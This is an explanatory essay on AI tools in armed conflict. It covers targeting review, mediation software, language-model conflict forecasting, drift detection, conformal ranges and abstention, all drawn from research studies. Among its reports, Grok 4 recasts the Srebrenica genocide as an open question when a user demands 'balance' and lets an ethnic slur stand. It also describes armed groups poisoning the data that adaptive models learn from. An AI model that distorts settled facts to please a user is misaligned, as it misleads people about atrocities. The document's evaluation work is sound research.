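Advice can also influence people who are free to ignore it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. Albright thinks the recommendations may change how much blame judges face for a mistake, because a judge who followed the algorithm can point to it, while one who overruled it is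 blamed alone. An officer who removes a name from a target list could feel the same pressure.

Reviewers also need time, and reports about Israel's war in Gaza suggest that some had very little. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected members. A manual check of several hundred names had found it about 90 percent accurate. Officers said they often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

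That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but hardly any other error. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers and rescue workers, whose communications resembled those of militants, or people who had been given a militant's old phone. The phone is a clear case of a broken leg. Its new owner may well be a man, so he would pass the check, and finding out that the phone used to belong to someone else takes longer than 20 seconds.

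If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, that would be 3,700 people. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name would finish in about 26 eight-hour days. At an hour per name, 50 officers would need about three months.

The Israeli army disputed this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the definitions in international law. The two accounts overlap less than they seem to, because the officers were describing what they did, while the army was largely describing what its rules require. The officers were anonymous, and the army has not published records that would show how long the reviews took.

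### Software that left the interpretation to mediators

Peace mediators usually have more time than targeting officers, so they can use software without letting it make decisions. Arana-Catania, van Lier and Procter (2022) built tools for a team mediating between the parties to the war in Yemen. The team had 177,789 words of notes from 14 rounds of dialogue in 2018 and 2019, and found it hard to track how each party's position had changed.

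One tool sorted passages into topics the mediators had chosen, and another looked for topics they might have overlooked. A third estimated how far apart the parties were on a given issue. The developers met the mediators every two weeks, showed them prototypes and changed the tools in response. They told the mediators to check the results against other sources before drawing conclusions. None of the tools recommended a settlement, and no score triggered an action.

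An extract from the notes shows why the mediators had to interpret them. Several delegates discussed whether Yemen should have a presidential council instead of a single president. One opposed the idea because he associated it with a coup and with earlier councils that had ended in war. Another said that "any model can succeed in one context and fail in another." A program can detect that both were talking about presidential councils, and perhaps that they disagreed. But a mediator has to know what the coup meant to the first delegate's party to judge whether he might accept a council under another name.

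The note-takers also left out hesitations and other sounds that might indicate a speaker's feelings, and a translator then turned the Arabic into English. A mediator who was in the room may remember that a delegate paused for a long time before saying no. But she may also build a theory on a pause that meant nothing, as the counsellors seem to have done with their interviews. Arana-Catania and colleagues suggest that mediators can use the tools to challenge prejudices that build up during a mediation. For example, a mediator who is convinced that a party never compromises can search two years of notes for the times it did.

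Nobody knows how well this works in live talks. The negotiations were suspended around the time the project ended, so the mediators had not yet used the tools on new material. Their feedback was about talks they had sat through, where they could easily recognise a mistaken result. Mistakes would be harder to notice during a negotiation, when it is not yet clear which remarks will matter.

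## Whether language models take the particular situation into account

The software that mediators used for the Yemen talks sorted text but left people to interpret it. Newer language models can do some of the interpreting. They generate text in response to a prompt, using patterns from very large collections of writing, and the prompt can include anything someone has put into words. The aid agency's logistics officer could paste in a driver's message about the crack in the bridge. A model could also use a report that a wall now separates a school from a naval base, or that two commanders agreed a truce last night.

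A language model has no information about events after its training cutoff, the date when developers stop collecting its training text, unless that information is in the prompt or the model can search for it. Even when the model has a recent report, it may give the report too little weight and fall back on what is usually true of the country. Its answer may also depend on how the question is worded, even when the situation is the same.

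How far the model shifts its estimate matters as well as the direction. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that the north road is closed, and that messages like the driver's are 50 times as common when it is closed as when it is open. The message raises the odds of closure from 4:96 to 200:96, which is a chance of about 68 percent. A model that raises its estimate only to 8 percent has shifted it in the right direction, but the estimate is still below the agency's 10 percent threshold, so the trucks go north.

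### Forecasts from a country's name

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, with almost no information about the current situation. Given only a country and a 30-day period, the models had to predict, yes or no, whether deaths in the fighting would exceed 130 percent of their recent level. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 132 of the 660 cases, which came from 22 countries.

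Nemkova grouped the countries by how many English-language news articles appeared for each recorded violent event or protest. The number ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven under-reported countries, but it happened in only 53. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the 120 cases from the four heavily reported countries, so it missed all five that occurred. It was still right in 96 percent of those cases, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare events.

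Nemkova used the F1 score instead. If *P* is the share of alarms that are right and *R* is the share of escalations that the forecaster catches, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A perfect forecaster scores 1. For comparison, Nemkova fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to eleven features of the recent violence and did not include the country as an input.

| Forecaster | Under-reported countries | In between | Heavily reported countries | All cases |
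|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, country and dates only | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |
| Regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| "Yes" every time | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |

Very different forecasts can have similar F1 scores. In the under-reported countries, answering "yes" every time catches all 53 escalations but raises 157 false alarms, while the regression catches 34 escalations and raises about 83 false alarms.

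Nemkova concludes that the models categorise countries instead of forecasting, but the first test gave them little information beyond a country's name and a date. A person given only "Myanmar" and a date would probably also give the same answer every month. The regression had data on the preceding weeks, so its higher score mostly shows that data on recent violence is useful for forecasting.

The second test is stronger evidence against the models, because both models' overall scores fell when Nemkova added the number of violent events in each of three earlier months. The comparison with the regression is still uneven, since the regression had more recent data, including deaths, and had learned from 968 earlier cases. But that doesn't explain why the models did worse with more information.

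The effect also varied by country. In Myanmar, GPT-4o with the counts caught all three escalations and raised only two false alarms. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, it caught none of seven. Nemkova suggests that the models lacked the context to interpret counts for each country, since 200 events might be normal in one and alarming in another.

The finding that models answer "yes" to everything is probably the one least likely to hold for current models, which can often search for news and reason at length before they answer. Nemkova accepts that newer reasoning models might behave differently.

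### When the models could read the news

The Iran war allowed a fairer test because it began after the tested models' training cutoffs, so they could not have learned how it went from their training data. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026 and gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 the news published before each one. The number of available articles grew from 158 at the first moment to 1,787 at the last, though only the most recent would fit in a prompt.

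The models often used details that set this war apart from earlier ones. The articles described a 12-day war in June 2025 in which Iran retaliated only weakly. Several models argued that Iran's leaders now had less to fear from a wider war because they had already survived one attack, whereas a program that relied on precedent would have predicted restraint again. When ships came under fire, Claude pointed out that cancelled insurance could close the Strait of Hormuz to trade even if Iran did not physically block it.

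The models differed in how they weighed the same facts. On 27 February, the day before the attack, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks. Claude gave more weight to the size of the American military build-up, which proved a better predictor. Later, Gemini rated Britain fairly likely to join the war, partly because opposition politicians were demanding it. Claude and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the fact that Britain had stayed out of the first strikes.

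Li and colleagues also asked the models for probabilities on 42 questions whose answers could be checked. The score was one minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event had happened by the time of writing, 0 if not). The models' average score was 0.72. They scored 0.79 on economic questions, 0.74 on the outbreak of war, and 0.67 on both political signals and the spread of the war to other countries.

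A model that always answered "50 percent" would score 0.50, so these results are better but not impressive. After nine countries had become involved, the average fell to 0.55, and Claude, which had done best on the eve of the war, scored 0.35. Each moment had only three to five questions, so one surprising event can change a score a lot.

This way of scoring also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a model that answers "70 percent" scores 0.58 on average, while one that answers "100 percent" scores 0.70. Some questions were also vague, such as whether the intensity of the conflict "could" begin to decrease. Li and colleagues treat the scores as secondary to the models' reasoning.

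The models were also asked at every moment how and when the war would end. At first, they predicted quick containment. GPT-5.4 predicted that fighting would ease within one to four weeks and that an interim agreement would follow within three months. By 6 March, it still predicted the first real easing in two to four weeks, but now predicted that a long frozen conflict would follow. Gemini pushed its forecast for the end of hostilities back to three to six months.

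The models changed their answers as the war widened. It is less clear how much of this change came from their own analysis, because news articles often contain commentators' predictions. A fairer test of independent reasoning would give the models reports of events without commentary.

### Whether asking a model to reflect helps

If a model overlooks something important, an obvious remedy is to ask it to check its answer. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested this remedy on 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Llama-3.3-70B had to predict whether deaths would exceed 130 percent of their recent level over the next 14 days, as they did in 65 of the cases. This time the prompt contained much more evidence, including conflict statistics, economic indicators and the forecasts of two statistical models.

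They compared six versions of the task. The first asked for a single answer. The second let the model reflect freely, and the third added five set questions, for example about how recent the evidence was. In the fourth, the model also chose from a list of types of doubt, such as "conflicting sources", but received the same instruction whichever it chose. In the last two, each type of doubt led to a different instruction. For example, the model had to compare conflicting sources one by one, or reconsider what was normal for the region if conditions had shifted. One of these versions used the type the model chose, and the other used a type picked at random.

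The first two columns below follow from the published F1 scores and the share of escalations caught.

| Version | Escalations caught, of 65 | Share of alarms that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 25 | 22% | 0.278 |
| Free reflection | 33 | 21% | 0.297 |
| Five set questions | 33 | 21% | 0.296 |
| Types of doubt, same instruction | 33 | 22% | 0.304 |
| Random type, different instructions | 38 | 24% | 0.338 |
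| Model's diagnosis, different instructions | 44 | 26% | 0.379 |
| "Yes" every time | 65 | 21% | 0.347 |

Since 21 percent of all cases escalated, about 21 percent of alarms raised at random would be correct. The first four versions did hardly better, despite the evidence in the prompt. Reflection made the model raise more alarms but did not make them more reliable. Only the last version beat answering "yes" every time, a comparison the paper doesn't include.

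Giving different instructions for different doubts seems to have helped a little, but the evidence is weak. Most differences between the versions could be due to chance. The model gave the same diagnosis, "model ambiguity", in about three-quarters of cases. With GPT-4o, randomly assigned types of doubt did slightly better than the model's own diagnoses (0.345 against 0.328). On 12 countries that the system's designers had not used, the full version scored slightly lower than simple reflection (0.280 against 0.290).

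A model that concluded it had too little evidence could not look for more, as the logistics officer could by phoning a driver, because it received only another instruction to think. Both models were also old when the paper came out, so the results may understate what a current model could do with a search tool.

### When balance is the wrong habit

A language model can also follow general habits over the facts of a case when it writes about a conflict instead of forecasting it. Aid organisations use a standard called conflict sensitivity, checking whether an action will deepen divisions between groups. They adopted it after well-meant aid had made conflicts worse in several countries. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) turned this standard into a test for language models.

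Kryshtal used 15 basic scenarios and five variations on each, for a total of 90 three-turn conversations. In one variation the user pressed the model to be "balanced", and in another the user's messages contained ethnic slurs or coded language. A second AI model scored each conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a failure. The test covered nine configurations, each a model with or without extra reasoning. Failure rates ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to 47 percent for Grok 4.

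The configurations failed most often when users demanded balance. Five of the nine failed in 80 to 100 percent of those conversations. For example, a user asked Grok 4 to revise a summary of the 1995 Srebrenica massacre to treat whether it was genocide as an open question. International courts have ruled that it was, but Grok removed the word "genocide" from the opening and presented the legal finding as one perspective among several.

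Presenting several views is a good habit when people disagree about taxes, but it is misleading when the question is about Srebrenica, because courts have already ruled on what happened there. The models' training data almost certainly included these rulings, so missing information does not explain the failure. A mediator may sometimes have good reason to use neutral words to keep both parties in the talks, but that doesn't require describing a settled legal finding as unsettled.

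Some models also missed the meaning of particular words. One user called Rohingya people in Myanmar "kalar", a slur, and suggested that their identity was false. Grok 4 didn't object, and described the name "Rohingya" as contentious. It failed 60 percent of the conversations with such language, while the best models failed none.

Models did not give better answers about conflicts with more news coverage. Some of their worst scores were on the conflicts between Israel and the Palestinians and between Russia and Ukraine, and some of their best were on scenarios about Rwanda and its neighbours. Kryshtal tentatively attributes this to models learning about older conflicts from court records and scholarship, but about current ones from competing news stories.

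Extra reasoning helped some models. With it, Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate fell from 17 to 8 percent overall and was only 7 percent in conversations that demanded balance. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate fell from 26 to 20 percent overall but was still 80 percent under pressure. GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose from 6 to 9 percent, a difference of about three conversations, which could be chance.

These percentages are uncertain. Each variation has only 15 conversations, so one conversation changes the rate by about 7 points. All the conversations were in English. The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also graded its own responses. Its scores were consistent when it judged the same conversations five times, but that doesn't show they were correct.

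These rates will probably not hold for the newest models. OpenAI's small models improved from 40 percent (GPT-4o-mini) to 6 percent (GPT-5.4-mini), but Grok 4 did no better than the older Grok 3 Mini. An aid agency would have to test the model it plans to use, including how it responds when a user pushes back.

### Advice that changes when the crisis does not

An adviser who takes the situation into account should give different advice when the facts change and similar advice when they don't. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tested whether language models give similar advice when the facts stay the same. They gave five models a simulated crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked for advice to the American president. Each model answered the same prompt 20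 times in its own words. Software then compared the meaning of every pair of answers.

All five models gave advice that varied in substance as well as phrasing. Some of this variation came from the randomness that developers build into how models choose words. But even with the randomness turned off, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter most models' advice more than the randomness had.

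Those models are now out of date, but newer ones have a similar problem. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences to the scenario. The models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in random order. In the scenarios about escalation, the options ranged from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons.

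The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Even a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give five matching answers on only 44 percent of prompts. But if every prompt were like that, at least four of the five answers would match on 84 percent of prompts, and the actual figure was 67 percent. The models were therefore much less consistent on some prompts. An official who asks only once can't tell whether a prompt is one of these, but asking five times takes little effort and would often reveal it.

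The country's name also affected the models' choices. Seven of the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use most often when they were advising North Korea, although the scenario was otherwise the same. Jensen and colleagues say their design can't show whether this reflects a stereotype or real differences in what North Korea can do without nuclear weapons. Three models also made nuclear choices more often after the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option. Some change is reasonable because a threat to survival is relevant, but the mention of an option is not a reason to choose it.

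A model can also be too consistent. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models play the leaders of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. The models differed widely in how far they escalated, but none made even a symbolic concession when it was losing, and they de-escalated only by becoming less aggressive. If such a model listed the options for a leader who needed a way out of a losing war, it might leave out concessions.

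These experiments show that a single recommendation is weak evidence of what a model would recommend in general. None of them has a correct answer to compare the recommendations with or shows how an official would use the advice.

### How far a new report moves a forecast

Language models also need to revise their forecasts by the right amount when news arrives. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built a test called EvolveCast, which has 1,613 cases pairing news items with questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. A model gave a probability before and after seeing the news, and the researchers compared the change with how the forecasts of the website's users had changed over the same period.

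The researchers concluded that the models revised their forecasts too little. Giving the models all the news since the question opened, instead of only the latest item, did not help and often made them worse at matching the direction in which people had revised theirs.

The evidence that the models are too cautious is weaker than it looks. The main measure was the squared gap between the model's change and the human one. If people raise their forecast by 10 percentage points, a model that leaves its forecast unchanged and one that raises it by 20 get the same score, so the measure can't show whether models react too little or too much. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to express a change of 3 percentage points. They saw only a headline, while the human forecasters could read whole articles. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters,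 so the result is little evidence about today's leading models.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, October 2026) tested 15 configurations of much newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on everyday situations. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly after news of a water festival nearby. Every configuration moved its probabilities in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. Jhang does not claim that these shifts were the right size, because nobody knows the correct probabilities.

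The wording of the new fact still affected the models' answers. Half the prompts presented the fact as something the model had learned, and half introduced it with "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. Discounting a rumour is sensible. If an anonymous message about the bridge is only five times as common when the road is closed, the chance of a closure should rise from 4 percent to about 17 percent, not to 68 percent. But in many configurations, the rumour wording also made the probability move the wrong way more often, as if a rumour of a crack were evidence that the bridge was sound. This could matter a lot in a conflict, where most information arrives as somebody's report.

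The answer format also affected the models' estimates. When Jhang asked for one number, the models often gave 0 or 100 percent, which left no room to move further in that direction. Asking for five possible estimates, each with a weight, made these extreme answers less common in all 15 configurations and made the models respond less to the new fact in most of them.

Models trained specifically to research and revise forecasts do better than EvolveCast would suggest. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) followed two such models as they worked through questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. On 229 questions from one set, the first model's score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last recorded forecast. It improved on two other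 sets too, although the last quarter of its research added little.

The second model improved on only two of the three sets, but it became more confident on all three. So if such a model's confidence rises from 70 to 90 percent during its research, an officer can't assume that the forecast has become more accurate.

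## Detecting change, stating uncertainty and declining to answer

A model's confidence does not reliably show whether it still works, so developers add other safeguards. They can monitor the data for change, retrain the model, replace a single forecast with a range, have the model pass hard cases to people, or test it beforehand in unfamiliar conditions. Most of these safeguards depend on finding out how earlier predictions turned out, which is often slow or impossible in a war.

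### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A drift detector is a program that raises an alarm when incoming data stop resembling earlier data. The simplest kind uses only the inputs. Steier and colleagues recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of numbers by finding the largest gap between their cumulative shares.

Suppose the aid agency counts vehicles on the north road. Fewer than 30 passed on 20 percent of the 730 days in the training records, but on 60 percent of the last 30 days. If the gap is no larger at any other count, the test result is 0.40. If nothing had changed and the days were independent, a gap above

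1.36 × √((730 + 30) / (730 × 30)) = 0.25

would occur only about 5 percent of the time, so the detector raises an alarm. For photographs, developers can instead train a second program to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does better than guessing, the inputs have changed.

These detectors don't need outcomes, so they can work on the day the data arrive. But they can't detect concept drift if the inputs look the same as before, as they might after a new commander stopped collecting tolls. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that a better design can't fix this, because any score computed from the inputs alone will have the same distribution as before if the inputs do.

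In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested several detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 examples, most with a change halfway through. An input-only detector found a change in the inputs after 1,000 examples but missed every change in the link between inputs and outcomes.

### Tracking errors

Other detectors count the model's mistakes. Suppose a model was wrong in 10 of its first 100 predictions. The standard deviation of that error rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. A typical rule raises an alarm when the error rate is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means above 19 percent. If the true error rate doubles to 20 percent, the next 100 outcomes have only a 54 percent chance of setting off the alarm. An agency that learns one outcome a day would need more than three months to collect them.

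A more sensitive rule for detecting change reacts sooner but raises more false alarms. In Oda's tests, one popular error tracker raised an alarm in 80 percent of runs where nothing had changed. When Oda tuned another to raise no false alarms, it missed every change of one of the two kinds tested.

Oda's own detector uses both inputs and outcomes, so it can also report which kind of change has occurred. It made no mistakes in 40 runs, though with so few runs its true error rate could be as high as 9 percent. It needed 500 to 1,650 examples after a change to detect it, which would take between 16 months and four and a half years at one example a day.

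Error tracking can also miss a conflict getting much worse. Suppose a model predicts two deaths for every reported clash. If clashes rise from 5 a week to 20 and deaths from 10 to 40, the model's errors may be no larger than before. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows mathematically that monitors that use only the errors cannot detect a family of such changes. The model is still accurate and doesn't need retraining, but an official would be wrong to conclude from the lack of a warning that nothing has changed.

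### Outcomes that arrive late, biased or never

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express, 2025) points out that much research on drift assumes the true outcome is available immediately after each prediction. In a conflict, the agency learns the same day whether a convoy got through, but counting the month's deaths takes longer, and nobody may ever establish who was in a bombed building. When Oda delayed the outcomes by 1,000 examples, his detector found changes in the link between inputs and outcomes exactly 1,000 examples later.

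Even recorded outcome data may change. UCDP publishes provisional records of deadly events every month, then drops some and adds others in its annual release. These revisions can make a forecast that seemed wrong in March look right a year later.

A delay in learning outcomes, by itself, only makes the measured error rate out of date. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* explains that the rate becomes biased when the chance of learning an outcome depends on the outcome itself or on the model's decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can't learn whether a jailed defendant would have missed a hearing.

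War also biases the data, because fighting drives away the people who report on it. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) cites research on Syria in which changes in recorded deaths may have reflected changes in reporting more than changes in the war. Suppose 100 people die in a district in January and reporters learn of 80. In February 200 die, but most reporters have fled and the rest learn of only 60. A model that correctly predicted an escalation would look wrong, and a no-change forecast of 80 would look fairly good.

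Random checks can remove the bias that comes from the model's own decisions. The agency could randomly select one in ten of the days when it diverts its trucks, and on those days phone a shopkeeper on the north road to ask whether the road is open. But if it diverts trucks on 30 days in a season, it would learn only three outcomes.

### What retraining repairs and what it can break

Retraining works well when the link between inputs and outcomes has changed. On one of Oda's streams, it raised accuracy from 60 to 86 percent. When only the inputs had changed, retraining on 2,000 new labelled examples raised accuracy only from 89.4 to 89.6 percent. An army would therefore want to know which kind of change had occurred before sending analysts to label 2,000 pictures.

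Developers can also retrain on a schedule, without a drift detector. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that drift alarms depend on which stretches of data a detector compares, and that people can seldom check whether an alarm was right. They compared methods on 11 streams of real data, such as electricity prices and weather records. Some methods adapted after every example, while two simple ones rebuilt a random forest at fixed intervals, using either all past data or only the latest batch. They then reran the two best adaptive methods, updating them only as often as the simple ones. On every stream, the most accurate of these four methods was one of the two simple ones.

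In that comparison, using all past data was best on eight of the streams. Using only the latest batch was best on electricity prices and on two sets of insect recordings made at changing temperatures. On one of the insect sets, the forest trained on recent data was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a forest that was never retrained. Old data often remain useful, but in a conflict with sharp breaks, recent data alone may work better, as they did for the insect recordings. The best-window formula given earlier describes this trade-off between keeping old data and dropping them.

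Recent data can also mislead if they come from a passing episode. Suppose somebody blocks the north road on 12 percent of days, and the agency estimates the risk from the last 100 days, using reports from people who live nearby. After a 30-day truce with no blockages, the estimate is

(70 × 0.12 + 30 × 0) / 100 = 8.4%.

That is below the agency's 10 percent threshold, so trucks start using the north road just as the truce ends. The estimate stays near 8.4 percent for another 70 days, until the truce begins to drop out of the window.

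An armed group could create such an episode on purpose. If it left the road open for 20 days, the estimate would fall to 9.6 percent and the trucks would come within its reach. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how planted data can set off false drift alarms and lead a model to adapt to a change that hasn't happened. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) adds that when developers update a model regularly, an attacker can watch how the model responds and adjust the next batch of data.

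Standard defences against false data look for odd records among mostly honest ones. According to *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025), they mostly don't suit models that keep learning from new data, because they assume that only a small fraction of the data is false. But a group that controls the north road can determine every record from it for weeks.

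Another defence is to average over more days, which limits the damage planted data can do. One false day can move a 100-day average by at most one percentage point, and a 400-day average by at most a quarter of a point. With the 400-day average, 20 quiet days would lower the estimate only from 12 to 11.4 percent, and the trucks would stay on the river road. But the longer average would react four times as slowly to a real change.

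### Giving a range instead of a number

Conformal prediction turns any model's forecasts into ranges that contain the true value at a known rate. Suppose a program predicts how long a convoy will take, and the agency has records of 99 past trips that the developers did not use to train it. The developers sort the program's errors on those trips by size and find that the 90th smallest is two hours. A forecast of seven hours then becomes a range of five to nine hours.

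The range should include the true time in 90 percent of cases, provided that the new trip and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true even if the model is bad, though its ranges will be wider. But if somebody mined the road yesterday, the new trip is not exchangeable with the old ones, and the 90 percent rate is no longer guaranteed.

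Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a version that adjusts as results come in. It has a setting, which is the share of past errors that the range leaves out, so a lower setting gives a wider range. After each outcome,

next setting = current setting + *g* × (target miss rate − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 10 percent and *g* = 0.05, a miss lowers the setting by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss.

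The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. After *T* forecasts with *M* misses, a setting that started at 0.10 has reached 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10*T* − *M*). It can't fall below −0.05, because a setting below zero gives a range that includes every possible outcome, so the next forecast can't miss. For the opposite reason, it can't rise above 1.05. *M* can therefore exceed a tenth of *T* by at most 3, or fall short of it by at most 19. Out of 1,000 forecasts, between 81 and 103 will miss, whatever happens in the war. (Gibbs and Candès state the looser limit, 19, in both directions.)

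This guarantee covers the total number of misses, not when they happen. Suppose an offensive begins every tenth week. A weekly forecast that misses the first week of every offensive and is right in the other nine weeks meets its 10 percent target exactly, but it fails whenever a warning would be most useful. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly describes the guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one.

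Adjusting the setting gives no protection at the first shock, because the setting changes only after a miss is recorded. Suppose a district's forecasts have never been wrong by more than 12 deaths, and an offensive starts killing 500 people a week. If the developers don't add the new errors to the list, the ranges will be far too narrow for three weeks while the setting falls from 0.10 to 0.055, 0.010 and −0.035. The range then covers any number of deaths, which is correct but useless. It takes seven hits to bring the setting back to zero.

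A long calm makes this worse. If nobody dies in a quiet district and the forecast is always zero, every week is a hit. After 80 such weeks the setting is 0.50, and it would take up to 12 misses in a row to push it below zero. A larger *g* would speed up the reaction, but it would also make the ranges swing more from week to week.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on share prices. For Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, ordinary conformal ranges failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed close to their target. But they measured success as an average over about two years of trading, so their results can't show how well the ranges did in the first days of the crisis.

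### Ranges for conflict forecasts

Most months in most countries have no conflict deaths, so a method's predicted ranges can include the true death toll 90 percent of the time overall and still often miss it in wars. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, found this with one of the models that make up the VIEWS forecasts. Ordinary conformal ranges with a 90 percent target included the true death toll in 98 percent of months without deaths, but only 52 percent of months with deaths.

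One remedy is to group past errors by death toll and calibrate each group separately. To decide whether a toll of 60 belongs in the range, the program compares the error that toll would imply with past errors in months that had similar tolls. With seven groups, from no deaths to 149 or more, the ranges included the true toll in about 90 percent of months with deaths and about 90 percent of months without.

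The ranges became wider, and some split in two. A forecast might read "no deaths, or between 40 and 300", which seems to describe a country on the edge of war fairly well. Randahl and colleagues mainly tested the method on months picked at random from 2000 to 2022, which makes old and new cases more alike than they would be in real forecasting. They report that a test split by date gave similar results, although the ranges contained the actual number slightly too rarely at the extremes.

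In *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026) forecast a country's path through a series of states instead of its death toll. Each month the country is in one of four states: peace, escalation, war or de-escalation. The definitions are loose, since "war" means only that at least one person died in both this month and the last. The method compares each possible path with rearrangements of the country's own history and keeps those that don't look unusual by comparison.

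Basarkar and colleagues used data up to December 2024 to forecast a set of possible paths for each of 86 countries, up to six months ahead. The share of countries whose actual path was in the set came close to the target. But the sets grow quickly as the forecast extends further ahead. In simulations based on these countries, six-month sets with a 95 percent target contained on average 50 of the 64 possible paths, so they ruled out very little.

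The sets also don't show how likely each path is. For Ethiopia and the Central African Republic, most paths in the twelve-month sets ended in conflict, and Basarkar and colleagues took this to mean a high chance of conflict. That doesn't follow, because many of those paths could be unlikely.

The study left out 105 countries that had almost always been at peace, and used Sweden to show why. After 420 months of peace, a standard statistical model predicted more peace with complete certainty, as it would have after six months. The conformal set contained many paths that ended in conflict, because a history without conflict gives the method almost nothing to rearrange. Neither result would help an official who wants warning of a first war.

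### Declining to answer

Abstention means a system declines to answer and passes the case to a person. Developers usually set a minimum confidence below which the system abstains. Suppose a recogniser classifies 1,000 objects a day. It has high confidence in 600 answers and gets 12 of them wrong, medium confidence in 250 and gets 25 wrong, and low confidence in 150 and gets 60 wrong.

| The program answers when it is | Objects answered | Wrong answers | Objects sent to people |
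|---|---|---|---|
| Sure or unsure | 1,000 | 97 (9.7%) | 0 |
| At least fairly sure | 850 | 37 (4.4%) | 150 |
| Very sure | 600 | 12 (2.0%) | 400 |

Passing the hardest 150 objects to people removes 60 errors from the program's answers. Passing them another 250 removes only 25 more, so each further gain in accuracy takes more of people's time. Whether the final decisions improve depends on how well people handle the hard cases and on whether the program's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. The Air Force's missile recogniser was overconfident, so it would have passed people almost none of the cases from its second sensor.

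Drift detectors can also abstain. In Oda's tests on borderline changes, a detector that checked the data repeatedly gave an answer in 63 percent of runs, but those answers were split about evenly between the two possibilities. A stricter version withheld an answer in these cases, but took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long as the first to detect clear changes.

A sudden change can lower a program's confidence in nearly all its answers at once. Suppose a recognition program refers objects to analysts when its confidence falls below a set minimum. It usually refers 150 a day, and the analysts can review 200. New camouflage raises the number referred to 800 a day. By the end of the third day, 1,800 objects are waiting, which would take nine days to review even if no more arrived. The commander could lower the minimum confidence to clear the queue, but the program would then be classifying the objects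 it identifies least reliably.

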